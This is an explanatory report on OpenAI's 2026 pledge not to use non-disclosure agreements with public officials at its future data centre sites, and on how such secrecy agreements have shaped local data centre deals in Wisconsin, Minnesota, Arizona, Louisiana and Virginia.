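# OpenAI's pledge to stop using broad secrecy agreements with officials over data centres

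## What OpenAI promised in November 2026

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, runs its AI models in data centres, which are very large buildings full of computers. Companies that want to build them in the United States have to deal with local and state officials over land, power, water and tax. They often ask those officials to sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts in which the officials promise not to reveal what they learn. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI promised not to ask officials for NDAs at its own future sites, except to cover some kinds of sensitive information.

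OpenAI made the promise in one sentence of *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*, the post that introduced its National Community Compact, a list of commitments to the places where it will build. OpenAI wrote that "we will not use non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) with public officials", but allowed "narrow protections covering legitimate security information, trade secrets, or proprietary or competitively sensitive information". Slashdot's *OpenAI Responds to US Midterm Elections With New Commitment to Communities* (2026) also contains the passage word for word.

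The exception partly contradicts the ban. A contract in which a county official agrees to keep the layout of a security system confidential is an NDA, even if OpenAI calls it something else, so officials may well go on signing confidentiality terms with the company. OpenAI has given up broad NDAs, which cover most or all of a project, often including the company's name and the fact that the project exists. OpenAI's sentence does not use the word "broad", but the word accurately describes what the promise rules out. How much stays secret depends on how widely the company interprets a phrase like "competitively sensitive".

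The pledge is worded more weakly in the Compact itself. *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’* (Sataua, 2026) reports that OpenAI undertakes there not to *require* officials to sign NDAs as a condition of discussions or negotiations. Suppose a county's development office offers a standard NDA to every company seeking land. OpenAI would have to decline if it "will not use" NDAs, but could sign if it only "will not require" them. The same applies when an official volunteers to sign because he thinks the company would like it. The Compact is the more formal of the two documents, so in a dispute OpenAI could reasonably point to the weaker version.

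### Who negotiates over a data centre

OpenAI's newest sites include a planned data centre in Effingham County, Georgia, which will cost $30 billion, cover 1,400 acres and provide 3.2 gigawatts of computing, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*. A large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt. OpenAI (2026) says it has an agreement for about 8 gigawatts at another new site, in Pike County, Ohio, and expects that campus to create 35,000 construction jobs and 2,500 long-term ones.

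Several companies may be involved in one data centre. The developer acquires the land and builds the site, the operator runs it, and the tenant uses the computers. In Saline, Michigan, for example, Related Digital is developing a data centre for OpenAI and the cloud-computing company Oracle. Microsoft also builds sites for OpenAI. These roles matter because OpenAI's promise covers only future sites that it both owns and operates.

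A city council or county commission usually decides whether land may be used for a data centre, and often how much tax the owner will pay. In July 2026, the city council of the small town of Clarksville, Arkansas, approved two bond ordinances for a data centre owned by Serverfarm, one for up to $50 billion and the other for up to $5 billion. Both came with an agreement for payments in place of taxes (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Residents then collected signatures to force a referendum on each ordinance.

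A site also needs an electricity utility, a state utility commission to approve what the utility charges, a regional grid operator to fit the new load into the system, and a water supplier. Some utilities, such as Georgia Power, are private companies. EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) describes an agreement that lets Georgia Power cut its deliveries to OpenAI's Effingham site by up to 1,000 megawatts when demand is high. Terms like these affect everyone else on the same grid, which is one reason residents want to know about them before anyone signs.

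Residents can try to find out by using a public-records law, which lets anyone request government documents, subject to a list of exemptions. One common exemption covers trade secrets, which are information that has economic value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Every state has some version of this exemption, as does the federal Freedom of Information Act. Spivack (2026) writes in *How private companies reaping taxpayer largesse use trade secrets* that AI companies seeking permission to build data centres press state and local governments to invoke it "at nearly every turn". So even an official who has not signed a secrecy agreement may withhold documents.

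Besides keeping documents secret, an NDA stops an official from talking about the project, even to the people who elected him. NDAs are normal in the data centre business. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) covered more than 30 proposals in 14 states, and local officials had signed NDAs in most of them.

### The rest of the Compact

The NDA clause sits inside a longer list. OpenAI will write a separate "local compact" for each site, adapting the national commitments to local priorities. At every site it says it will:

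- pay the full cost of its electricity and of the infrastructure needed to serve it, and give financial assurances before major spending begins, so that other customers do not pay if it delays, shrinks or cancels the project;
- draw up a water plan, favour cooling systems that reuse their water or need little of it, and publish the site's water and electricity use;
- publish construction plans and independent noise studies;
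- publish the number of jobs it expects to create, work with unions and training providers, and report each year on hiring and apprenticeships;
- put money into priorities that residents help to choose;
- give residents a local contact for as long as the site exists, and report publicly every year on how it is doing.

OpenAI has already started funding local priorities in some places. It is paying $4.8 million for free school meals for all 14,000 students in Effingham County. In Pike County, OpenAI and its partner there, SB Energy, have together committed $6 million to childcare.

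News reports differ on when residents will see the construction plans and noise studies. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, incorrectly wrote that OpenAI would share them before construction begins. OpenAI's post promised them "before operations begin and annually afterward", and EconoTimes reported the same timing. Read strictly, the commitment would let OpenAI publish construction plans after the buildings are already built. Construction and operations can begin years apart. The Georgia site, for example, will open in phases between 2028 and 2032.

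The NDA clause is more important than its single sentence suggests, because most of the Compact's disclosures come late. Nobody can publish a site's actual water use until the site is using water, or an annual hiring report until there has been a year of hiring. The council votes on zoning and tax long before then. At that stage, residents depend on OpenAI's promises to involve them "early enough to ensure their input shapes project plans" and not to bind their officials to silence. If officials cannot talk freely, early involvement is not worth much, because residents would know only what the company chose to tell them.

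Alongside the Compact, OpenAI published a Compute Campus Policy Blueprint, a set of proposals to lawmakers that includes industry-wide limits on NDAs. "Compute campus" is the company's new name for a large AI data centre. The brand strategist Allen Adamson criticised the name, telling Sataua that "a campus implies a university, not a warehouse" and that a company cannot solve a problem with a new name.

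### From January to November

OpenAI had already made promises to host communities in January 2026, when it published a plan for the towns around Stargate, its programme of data centre building with partners such as Oracle. OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026) contains much of what later went into the Compact: a tailored plan for each site, a commitment to pay its own way on energy, low-water cooling, and local training. It contains no promise about NDAs. The closest it comes is a line about planning "transparently and proactively" with utilities, regulators and grid operators, but this concerns the power supply, and a company could plan transparently with a utility while both withheld information from the public.

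Over the summer the promises became more specific. When OpenAI announced the Georgia project in July, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told Axios that companies would only win approval for such projects by doing right by the communities, which had become "a lot more sophisticated" (*OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia*, 2026). OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* already described plans for a local Compact with "clear accountability measures". In an August letter about its Texas projects, OpenAI (2026) promised the state and local communities accurate and timely information on electricity and water use, infrastructure investments and public incentives. The same month, OpenAI said it would publish an annual report on the Ohio project and work with residents and officials on an Ohio Community Compact.

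On 1 November, two days before the midterm elections, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for Axios, that OpenAI would start a policy and publicity campaign right after the vote. The company would offer community compacts, propose state laws giving residents a say in projects, and try to get people to say "AI compute campuses". Lehane's team had been stockpiling policy proposals since August, some new and some repackaged. The column does not mention NDAs.

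On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Montminy (2026), in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, calls it the largest wave of such votes on record. Voters sided with limiting data centres in 40 of the 41, according to Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, a count for the election reference site Ballotpedia. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

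"Forty of 41" does not mean forty bans, though. Bonatesta sorts the results like this:

| What voters did | Measures |
|---|---|
| Approved a full ban | 5 |
| Approved a partial ban | 12 |
| Approved a six-month moratorium | 3 |
| Approved other limits (zoning rules, votes on large projects, financial guarantees) | 5 |
| Approved a non-binding statement of opposition | 2 |
| Rejected a non-binding statement of support | 7 |
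| Rejected a rezoning or a new permitted use that would have let data centres in | 5 |
| Rejected a term summary for talks with a developer | 1 |

Twenty of the 40 were bans or moratoriums, and nine were statements with no legal force. None of the categories is about secrecy. The closest case was in Ashville, Ohio, where voters could read the outline of a deal with the data centre company EdgeConneX and objected to it. They rejected a summary of terms that was to guide the village's negotiations with the company.

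Voters had already favoured limits in all six local measures decided earlier in the year. Including the November results, they had favoured limits in 46 out of 47 measures by the middle of that month. Four more votes were due in December in Arkansas, Maine and North Dakota.

OpenAI published the Compact on the morning of 5 November, less than two days after the polls closed.

### A response to the vote, or work already under way

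Much of the coverage treated the announcement as a reaction to the election, and OpenAI's own statements supported that reading. Lehane wrote on LinkedIn that day that voters had made their concerns about data centres clear and that "we need to listen and respond with concrete action". He also said that data centres had come to represent wider worries, including communities losing control over their futures. ABC News' *OpenAI issues new data center policies after midterm elections* (2026) noted that many of the winning Democrats had voiced concern about the facilities. Three days later, Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026) described OpenAI as moving quickly to counter fears that the new Congress would slow the industry down.

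OpenAI says it was working on the pledges before the vote, a claim Moon (2026) reported with some scepticism in *OpenAI says it will protect local resources and report on the impact*. The claim is true of the Compact as a whole. The January plan, the Georgia and Ohio projects and the Axios column all came before the vote, and a company is unlikely to write a national list of commitments and a legislative programme from scratch in a day and a half.

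But work that began before an election can still be a response to it. VandeHei and Allen reported that the Democrats would probably win the House and that OpenAI wanted to "get in sync with the new Washington". Local votes had gone against data centres all year. OpenAI most likely expected the result, prepared its response and held it until after the vote.

The case for long preparation is weaker for the NDA clause. The January plan does not include it, which is decent evidence that OpenAI had not settled on it by then. The Axios column does not mention it either, but that proves little because the column gave the data centre proposals only one paragraph. OpenAI may have decided on the clause at any point between January and November, and the public record does not narrow the date further.

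OpenAI's motive for making the promise matters more than the date, because it affects whether the company will keep it. Lehane's remark in July suggests a more durable motive than getting through a week of bad news, which would give OpenAI little reason to keep the promise once attention moved on. OpenAI needs permits from local officials, who answer to voters, and voters were turning against data centres well before November. That motive will last as long as the company has sites to build and councils can refuse them.

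## How a secrecy agreement with officials works

Residents often hear about a data centre more than a year after their officials do. In Beaver Dam, a Wisconsin city of 16,000 people where Meta is building a $1 billion data centre, the gap was 14 months. Wisconsin Watch's *At least 4 Wisconsin communities signed secrecy deals for billion-dollar data centers* dates each step there, and negotiations elsewhere have followed much the same order.

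### From first contact to public vote

A company usually first approaches a state commerce department or a town's economic development office while it is still comparing sites. In 2019 Amazon's cloud division approached Maryland's Commerce Department. Boondoggle's *REVEALED*, by the subsidy critic Pat Garofalo, quotes the emails that followed. Amazon proposed a "blind" request for proposals, in which the state would invite counties to bid for a data centre without naming the company. Amazon would present its standard NDA only once it had narrowed the list and wanted to visit. An Amazon manager asked whether the county would sign it unchanged, since there was no time to negotiate, and the state official replied that the county "would most definitely sign".

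At this point a few state officials know who the company is, county officials know that somebody wants a site, and residents know nothing. Residents can influence only the general zoning code. Susan Bourgeois, who runs the state agency Louisiana Economic Development, told Type Investigations (2026) that communities which don't want data centres should pass rules against them in advance. Bruce Hamilton, who directs the First Amendment Clinic at Tulane Law School, replied that towns can't reasonably legislate against every industry that doesn't yet exist in their area.

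The company then chooses a code name for the project and uses a shell company to sign the papers. The code name lets officials mention the project in an email or on an agenda without identifying anyone. A shell company holds property or signs contracts on behalf of its real owner, and Quartz (2026) notes that people can form one in Delaware or Nevada without disclosing who owns it. Beaver Dam's development corporation signed its NDA on 1 December 2023 with a shell company called Balloonist LLC. The document mentioned neither Meta nor a data centre, and it forbade the corporation to reveal even "the existence of the project".

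Meta went further in Rosemount, Minnesota, by using several names, according to public records Kaszuba cites in *How Meta wanted*. The company used the name Jimnist LLC with the city and "Bigfoot" in other dealings. One of its representatives wrote to the University of Minnesota, which was selling the land, as "Ken Confidential". A local college official didn't realise that Bigfoot was the project he already knew about.

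Talks on land, power, water and tax come next. Landowners may also be asked to sign an NDA. In Mason County, Kentucky, three men offered a family $10 million for a 250-acre farm but would not name the buyer, NBC News reported. The NDA they offered didn't name the buyer either, and the family refused to sign. Five months later, county officials said publicly that a data centre developer was scouting the area.

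Officials make some of the decisions at this stage in public, but residents would struggle to recognise them. In July 2024 Beaver Dam's council voted 12–0 for a preliminary agreement with a second shell company, Degas LLC. In November it created a special tax district to help fund the development. Neither meeting's agenda or minutes mentioned a data centre. Two months after Menomonie, another Wisconsin city, signed an NDA with Balloonist, its council amended the land-use ordinance to include data centres under "warehousing". A resident who had followed Bourgeois's advice and checked the zoning code could have missed the change.

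Residents should have the most power at the zoning application, because officials have to hear them and can still refuse it. Rosemount's planning commission held its hearing in December 2022. The hearing lasted six minutes, and the only speaker was a consultant for the project, who said the applicant "was still confidential". The commission unanimously approved the master development plan. The university named Meta nine months later.

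In Rosemount, the public process didn't bring out all the information about the proposed data centre. TJ Ciccone, a vice president at Oracle, argues that the process does bring out all the information about such proposals, "NDA or not" (Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret*). That may be truer now that new proposals draw crowds.

The public announcement comes last, and sometimes in stages. Beaver Dam disclosed a "potential data center project" in February 2025 without naming the company. A news report identified Meta in April, and Meta confirmed it in December. In Rapides Parish, Louisiana, a state-created board approved a $3.6 billion project by the developer Applied Digital on 23 April 2026, with little discussion. The state announced the deal in May, and residents got to question the company at a town hall in June, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies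 and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026).

Garofalo says that by the time of the announcement "it's really too late for any sort of democratic involvement". He is mostly right about the terms of a deal, which residents can hardly bargain over by then, but they can sometimes still stop the project. Menomonie's mayor put its data centre on hold two months after the city announced it. In Tucson, Arizona, the city council rejected the Project Blue development after a public outcry, although the developer then pressed on outside the city limits. In Louisiana, a large project still needs environmental permits, which are open to public comment, and the elected utility commission has to approve its electricity deal.

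### What the contracts say

Louisiana has some of the strictest agreements on record. Type Investigations (2026) and the Gulf States Newsroom obtained confidentiality agreements signed by at least 121 employees of Governor Jeff Landry, from senior aides to temporary staff. The agreements are with the governor's office, not with a company, and they cover everything the employees learn at work. Louisiana Radio Network therefore described them too narrowly when it called them part of the state's negotiations with Meta, which is building a $50 billion data centre in Richland Parish. OpenAI's pledge could not affect these agreements, since a governor can silence his staff whatever a company has promised. They are still useful to compare with the company contracts, because they take most of the usual clauses to an extreme.

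Landry himself also signed an NDA with Laidley LLC, Meta's data centre subsidiary, on 23 April 2024. WRKF's *Gov. Jeff Landry personally signed an NDA with Meta* (2026) examines the document, which the state released with the company's name blacked out in response to a request for records about Meta. The City of Tucson's *Mutual Non-Disclosure Agreement* (2025), by contrast, is a blank form from a city that had begun revising its NDAs after the row over Project Blue.

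The definition of confidential information matters most. For Landry's staff, it is "information of any nature whatsoever" that they acquire through their jobs. Landry's agreement with Laidley covers pricing, financial information and "proposed terms", which could well include public money. Louisiana Economic Development, for example, expected Meta to claim a new rebate of state and local sales tax on its equipment. The agreement also covers its own existence and the fact that the two sides are talking. *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* (Uphaus, 2024) quotes Amazon's NDAs with two Virginia localities, which extend to anything that "reasonably should be considered as confidential". An official has to guess what that includes, and a cautious one will treat doubtful information as confidential.

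Tucson's form is narrower. To keep information confidential, the company has to mark its documents as confidential or, for anything it said aloud, confirm in writing within ten days that it was confidential. The city may disclose what it already knew, worked out for itself or lawfully got from someone else. But the form also makes the existence and progress of the talks confidential, so it is still a broad NDA.

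Landry's press secretary, Elizabeth Crochet, signed both the office's agreement and one with Meta. The Meta agreement bars her from "confirming or commenting on any information, public or otherwise" about the company without its written permission. Her job is to answer reporters' questions, but she would need written approval from both Landry and Meta to discuss a data centre that has been in the news since 2024. A Meta manager, Ryan Daniels, told Type Investigations that the company lets officials discuss a site's location and environmental effects once a project advances. That may be Meta's practice, but Crochet's agreement requires written permission even to discuss public information.

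One official's signature on a secrecy agreement may bind others who never saw it. In 2023, the procurement director of Pima County, which surrounds Tucson, signed an NDA with Amazon. Matt Heinz, an elected county supervisor, told Arizona Luminaria (2025) that he hadn't known the agreement existed, and that someone would have to decide whether it could bind officials who hadn't signed it. Heinz said he found out when a developer's spokesperson called to accuse him of breaking it. Arizona Luminaria (2025) later reported that the county had also promised not to tell its own staff the company's name unless the law required it.

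An NDA can't override a public-records law, so companies ask officials to warn them before releasing documents. Tucson's form requires the city to tell the company promptly when someone requests the company's documents, and to raise any legal exemption that applies. If the city still decides to release them, it must give the company enough time to ask a court to block the release. Pima County promised Amazon ten days' notice. An Amazon agreement that the Virginia Coalition for Open Government examined required two business days' notice.

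Landry's agreement requires his office in Louisiana to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to limit the disclosure and seek a court order against it before releasing anything. In Tucson, a company that wants secrecy has to go to court itself. David Cuillier, who directs a freedom-of-information project at the University of Florida, said the Louisiana terms mean hauling people into court for using their right to request records.

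The length of the silence varies enormously:

| Agreement | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| Landry's staff | Indefinitely, including after they leave |
| Landry and Laidley LLC | Five years after the relationship ends; indefinitely for trade secrets |
| Pima County and Amazon | Five years from signing, or until the project is complete if that is sooner |
| Rosemount and Jimnist LLC | Two years |
| Louisiana Economic Development, some single-project NDAs | Until the announcement |
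| Louisiana Economic Development, general NDAs | Up to a legislator's whole term |
| Tucson's form | Three years, plus three after the city returns the information, but ending at least 90 days before a public hearing to approve the project |

Jimnist had asked Rosemount for five years and the city talked it down to two, so officials do have some room to negotiate.

Both parties to Tucson's form accept in advance that a leak may cause "irreparable harm". That wording makes it easier for a company to get a court order telling officials to stop talking, without having to show how much money it lost. The governor's office can fire employees who break its agreement, and can sue them even after they leave. A company can also respond to a leak by taking its project elsewhere. A local business leader warned Pima County's supervisors that Project Blue's operator would "walk" if anyone named it before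 the approvals were complete, the Arizona Daily Star reported.

Lawyers doubt that the staff agreements would survive a challenge. The First Amendment limits how far a government can punish its employees for speaking as citizens about public matters. Hamilton reviewed the text for Type Investigations and called its scope "breathtakingly overbroad". He thought that restricting so much speech for ever was "likely unconstitutional". He also thought that the ban on "indirectly" revealing information and a clause committing staff to sign further agreements on request might be unenforceable. Eric Holl, an adviser to the previous governor, called the document "basically a gag order" and said he could not have done his job under it. Even an unenforceable agreement can keep staff quiet, because few junior employees will risk a lawsuit to test it.

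The governor's lawyer, Angelique Freel, said that the agreements stop staff from passing sensitive information to lobbyists, and that the state can lose its legal right to withhold a record if one employee leaks it. Her first concern is valid, because Landry's former policy director, who signed an agreement, left in January 2026 to start a consulting firm, and Meta is one of his lobbying clients. But a contract limited to privileged records and inside information about negotiations would address that concern and leave a former intern free to talk about everything else.

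### Why companies ask

The most concrete reason for secrecy is land prices. Neila Wilson, who works on data centres for the payments company Visa, said at an event reported by Bisnow that once a seller learns who the buyer is, "the price goes up exponentially". After Meta's plans in Louisiana became public, a nearby tract went on sale at $40,000 an acre, more than 4.5 times what the state had paid for Meta's site, according to AI News (2025). That is only an asking price, but it supports Wilson's point. The risk of a higher price justifies hiding the buyer's identity and purpose until the buyer has a contract for the land.

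The objection is that the seller loses whatever the buyer saves, and the seller is sometimes the public. Because of an NDA, Pima County's supervisors did not have complete information when they voted to sell 290 acres for Project Blue (Tucson Spotlight's *Secrecy around Project Blue prompts calls for NDA limits*).

Companies also don't want competitors to know where they are going or how fast, according to Tricia Braun, who heads an industry coalition in Wisconsin. That could justify hiding the name, size and timetable until the company applies for approval, but the secrecy may not last. Stacie McDonald, whose firm helps developers talk to residents, said that workers at a site "tell the whole town", making it the "worst kept secret ever" (Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*).

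Companies also want secrecy because places compete for their projects. Bourgeois said that a company scouting several states doesn't want Louisiana to know what Mississippi is offering. The Uptime Institute (2026), a research body for the data centre industry, says secrecy can help developers get better deals on land and subsidies, or "play one location off against another". Garofalo traces the practice to Amazon's contest for a second headquarters in 2018, when bids reached billions of dollars because no city knew what the others had offered. This is a bad reason for an official to sign an NDA, even if it benefits the company, because the hidden information would help the official to strike a better bargain.

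The case for long secrecy is strongest for security and technical designs. Google and others say that NDAs let them talk to officials while protecting building designs and new technology, and the public can judge a tax break without seeing the layout of a security system. This could justify keeping drawings and specifications secret for as long as the design is in use, but not the company's name or its water use. The trade-secret exemption may protect the designs even without an NDA.

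Daniels said that Meta uses NDAs to prevent speculation about projects that never happen. A company looking at ten towns has a fair case for not alarming all ten, but the case weakens when it asks one of them for a decision. Braun herself thinks officials should tell the public once a proposal is ready for elected officials to consider. Beaver Dam didn't meet even that standard, since its council had voted twice before the announcement. Secrecy also produces speculation. Tucson admitted on its web page about the project that NDAs had "constrained fact-sharing", and hoped that publishing the details would replace the "misinformation and speculation" that had spread meanwhile (City of Tucson's *Project Blue*).

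Applied Digital's chief executive, Wes Cummins, gave a less familiar reason in an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public. His company is publicly traded, so news of a new campus could move the share price, and he said an NDA keeps officials from unknowingly breaking insider-trading rules. This would justify silence until the company announces the project to investors. But a promise not to talk may do little to prevent trading. Julia Letlow, a member of Congress from Louisiana, signed Laidley's NDA on 29 June 2024 and began buying Meta and Nvidia shares within months, WBHM (2026) reported. The state announced Meta's project that December. Her representative says she had no role in directing any of her trades (Louisiana Radio Network, 2026). Publishing the plans would also remove the danger, because they would no longer be inside information.

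### Why officials sign

Officials mostly fear that the company will go elsewhere. Tyler McHugh, who runs Mason County's industrial development authority, expected the data centre to create about 400 well-paid jobs in a county that was losing people. He told NBC News that if he said publicly what he knew, it would end up on Facebook and become "a huge mess", and that companies don't want to deal with that. Bourgeois said that without NDAs her agency's work "just doesn't happen".

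West Feliciana Parish in Louisiana secured a $10 billion data centre without any NDAs. The parish president, Kenny Havard, chose not to use them. Officials put the water and power agreements, the land appraisals and the signed deal on the parish website. Residents still worry about water, noise and the tax incentives, but they can look up what the incentives are. Havard would accept an NDA if a company wanted to show him proprietary information, but not for land sales or tax breaks. The case shows that a very large project can go ahead with this much disclosure, though not that every company would accept it.

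Openness may even help a developer. David Tolson, chief executive of DBT Data, told Bisnow that his company's promise to share detailed plans before filing them won it support in a community that had rejected five earlier projects. He has an interest in telling that story, but it fits the trouble secrecy has caused elsewhere.

A council that refuses to sign a secrecy agreement may lose the project to one that agrees, and gain nothing by refusing. If every council refused, companies would still have to build somewhere. A company pledge or a state law avoids this problem because no town has to be the first to refuse.

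Officials also sign because they can't find out anything otherwise. John Estill, Mason County's attorney, said the county's leaders would rather not be under an NDA but could not stay informed without one. Bourgeois argues more broadly that NDAs let her agency bring in legislators and mayors who would once have heard nothing until the end. More officials may well know more as a result, but voters benefit only if those officials use what they know on voters' behalf, and voters can't check whether they did. KPEL reported that the Louisiana legislator Jeremy Stine has defended NDAs as a seat at the table but could not name a project that his own had brought to the region.

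Doing without an NDA doesn't guarantee openness either. Officials in DeForest, Wisconsin, signed none, yet village staff were planning with a developer seven months before the public heard of the project. Port Washington told Wisconsin Watch that it had signed no NDA for the $15 billion data centre that OpenAI, Oracle and Vantage are building there, though OpenAI's partners had signed confidentiality agreements with a state agency. Residents still accused the mayor of secrecy and tried to recall him.

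Pima County's supervisors voted to end NDAs 90 days before any county body votes on a project, and Tucson's form has a similar limit. Companies can still compare sites privately, and residents get three months to read the terms. But Tucson counts the 90 days back from a public hearing to approve the subject of the agreement, so its limit might not cover an early vote on a preliminary deal with an unknown company, like the one Beaver Dam held.

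## How common the agreements are and what they hid

The most thorough count of these agreements comes from Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and his student Viktor Newby sent public-records requests to every Virginia locality with an existing or proposed data centre. They found that 25 of the 31 localities had at least one NDA with a data centre company, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. They published the count in the *Virginia Mercury*, a news site, on 30 April 2025, and journalists, campaigners and researchers such as the AI Now Institute have quoted it since.

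The count grew out of a smaller project. In 2024, Uphaus reported, Newby and another student, Victoria Gallaway, wanted basic facts about the data centres planned around Fredericksburg, such as their floor area, energy use and cooling. They couldn't find them anywhere, so they asked for the NDAs instead. By October, six localities had handed some over, a seventh was still preparing its reply, and King George County had been "largely unresponsive". The contracts didn't always show who had signed them. Caroline County blacked out one company's name, and Culpeper County had an agreement with "The Company".

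Bonds and Newby found that 25 of 31 localities had signed at least one NDA over data centres. People often misquote this as 25 of 31 projects, as Wisconsin Watch and NPR's August 2026 report on NDAs, carried by Michigan Public, both did. A county with six data centres and one NDA counts the same as a county that signed one for every project, so the figure doesn't measure how many data centres local governments kept secret.

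The count could overstate or understate data centre secrecy. Fredericksburg's NDA with Amazon dates from 2018 and concerned a project that apparently never went ahead. The students also noted that Amazon may have signed some NDAs while looking for warehouse sites. But Bonds told NBC News that the true number was probably higher, because officials can define an NDA in a way that keeps it out of the public record. SWVA Today reported that Orange County's staff withheld two NDAs from a resident who asked for them, citing an exemption for economic development records, until the county's board stepped in.

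The Virginia Coalition for Open Government, which gave Bonds an award in 2026, put the result at 31 of 35 localities. That may be an updated count or a mistake, but Bonds's own university reported 25 of 31. On either count, at least four in five of the localities had signed.

### Counts from other states

Counts elsewhere are rougher. Wisconsin Watch looked at the state's seven biggest projects and found NDAs in four. Kenosha signed one with Microsoft in May 2024, six months before news reports revealed that an NDA was concealing the operator's name. Janesville's hid less, because the city signed it two months after announcing that developers had approached it about a data centre.

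In Minnesota, eight cities, two counties and at least one state agency and one school district have signed NDAs, according to the Minnesota Star Tribune. North Mankato agreed to one five minutes after a developer emailed to ask for it. The Frontier named five Oklahoma cities whose officials had signed NDAs in the past two years. Neither state's figures show how many places refused or were never asked.

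NBC News' review of 14 states is the closest thing to a national count. Five elected officials in different counties told NBC that the agreements stopped them from sharing information with constituents. Reporters tend to investigate projects that residents are already fighting, so their samples may contain more secrecy than usual. Still, the results are consistent across enough states to show that non-disclosure agreements are ordinary practice for large data centres, though nobody can give a reliable national percentage.

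NPR reported in August 2026 that records requests had turned up at least 54 NDAs signed by elected officials in Louisiana since Governor Landry took office in early 2024. Not all of these were for data centres. The broadcast version, on KANW (2026), added that some didn't specify a project or concerned other large industrial developments. Type Investigations, which had found at least 50 signatories by March, mentioned one NDA for a Hyundai steel mill and another for a golf tournament.

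The Louisiana records show a change of policy. No elected official signed an NDA with the state's economic development agency in the last four years of the previous governor's term. Shreveport's mayor, Tom Arceneaux, said he had taken part in earlier business talks without signing anything. This makes it hard to accept the agency's claim that it can't do its work without NDAs, at least for elected officials.

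### Tucson

The best-documented case is Project Blue, a plan for up to ten data centres. Officials signed at least three agreements. Pima County signed an NDA with Amazon in 2023 and another in June 2024 with IPI Management LLC, a Delaware company. Barbra Coffee, Tucson's director of economic initiatives, signed a third for the city. The Arizona Daily Star obtained the county's 2024 agreement, which covers a long list of technical material and "cost, real estate, and performance data".

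Before the county voted, three of its five supervisors told the Arizona Daily Star that they would not approve the project without full details. They did not have its water and electricity figures. On 17 June 2025 the board still voted 3–2 to rezone the land and sell it to the developer, Beale Infrastructure, without knowing who would use the data centres.

Tucson's city council members don't sign NDAs, but the one Coffee signed still affected them. Nikki Lee, whose ward would have contained the site, told Arizona Luminaria that she was briefed on the draft development agreement in May and couldn't discuss it publicly until July. Her colleague Rocque Perez said no NDA covered him, but he knew only what the public knew, and not knowing the end user limited what he could say. Mayor Regina Romero had met the project's leaders in 2023 to promote the city, but said she hadn't known they were planning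 a data centre.

In July, in response to a records request from Arizona Luminaria, the county administrator released a 2023 memo that named Amazon. County officials later called the release a mistake. The city published some of the expected water and energy figures the same month. Residents had meanwhile built their own online dashboard to estimate them. On 6 August the council voted unanimously against annexing the land, a step the project needed to get city water.

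The council had only refused to annex the land, although NBC News reported that it had struck the project down. The county had already approved the rezoning and the sale, so Beale continued outside the city with an air-cooling system that doesn't use the local water supply, according to Axios' *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County* (2025). Amazon withdrew after the cooling change. Supervisor Matt Heinz said the city's decision had contributed to the developer's change of course, according to KGUN 9's *Amazon Web Services no longer attached to Project Blue*. The county completed the land sale that December, KGUN 9 reported. The site is now under construction, and Beale says it could finish the first phase by the end of 2028, according to Kunichoff's *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* (2026).

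Secrecy explains only part of this. The Star reported that it helped bring about the council's vote, but residents of a desert city would probably have objected to the water use even without a secrecy agreement. The county might also have voted the same way, since Heinz and the board's chair, Rex Scott, still supported the project that autumn, when Amazon's involvement was public. Secrecy most clearly affected the timing. If the water figures had come out before 17 June, residents could have fought the project while the county was still free to keep its land.

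Pima County tightened its NDA rules that September but reportedly concluded that it couldn't amend contracts it had already signed. A year later, *Another secret data center* (Ferguson, 2026) reported that an NDA county staff signed in early 2025 was still concealing a different data centre, near the town of Sahuarita. Supervisors had discussed the project in closed session, and the public didn't know exactly where it would be built. Some supervisors were frustrated that staff had bound them to the agreement without their knowledge.

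The board then voted 4–1 to extend its rules to more kinds of development, AZ Luminaria reported. The county also drafted a letter asking companies with older agreements to accept the new time limits, which start at 180 days and can't exceed two years.

### Shreveport and Memphis

In Shreveport, Louisiana, Amazon's data centre plans stayed secret until the company and the governor were ready to announce them. In November 2025 a resident named Abigail Whittington heard that a data centre might be coming and asked her mayor and several state legislators about it, but none of them gave her an answer. On 23 February 2026 Governor Jeff Landry announced that Amazon would spend $12 billion on data centres in Caddo and Bossier parishes. Louisiana Economic Development's *Amazon Selects Louisiana for $12 Billion Data Center Campuses* said construction would begin "in the coming weeks". Less than six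 months later Amazon added another Shreveport campus and raised its planned spending to $18 billion, according to the agency's *Amazon Grows Northwest Louisiana Planned Investment to $18 Billion*.

Exactly who had signed is less clear. Type Investigations wrote that all the officials Whittington asked had NDAs, while *‘A muzzle on elected officials’*, The Lens' version of the same story, says "many of them" did. The weaker wording is safer. Arceneaux confirmed he had signed an NDA for a "major project" at a company's request, but wouldn't name the project or the company. Danny McCormick, who represents rural Caddo Parish in the state legislature, said nobody had asked him to sign one and that he hadn't known about Amazon until the announcement.

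The consumer group Public Citizen, which wants states to ban these agreements, uses Shreveport as an example. Noël writes for the group in *The Secret Data Center Buildout* that residents learned of the project, and of a proposal to sell it up to five million gallons of water a day, only from the governor's announcement. That is mostly right, but Whittington had heard a rumour three months earlier, and BIZ Magazine reported that local officials had raised questions about Caddo Lake and the public water supply before the announcement. Still, residents had no company name to look up and nobody who would answer their questions.

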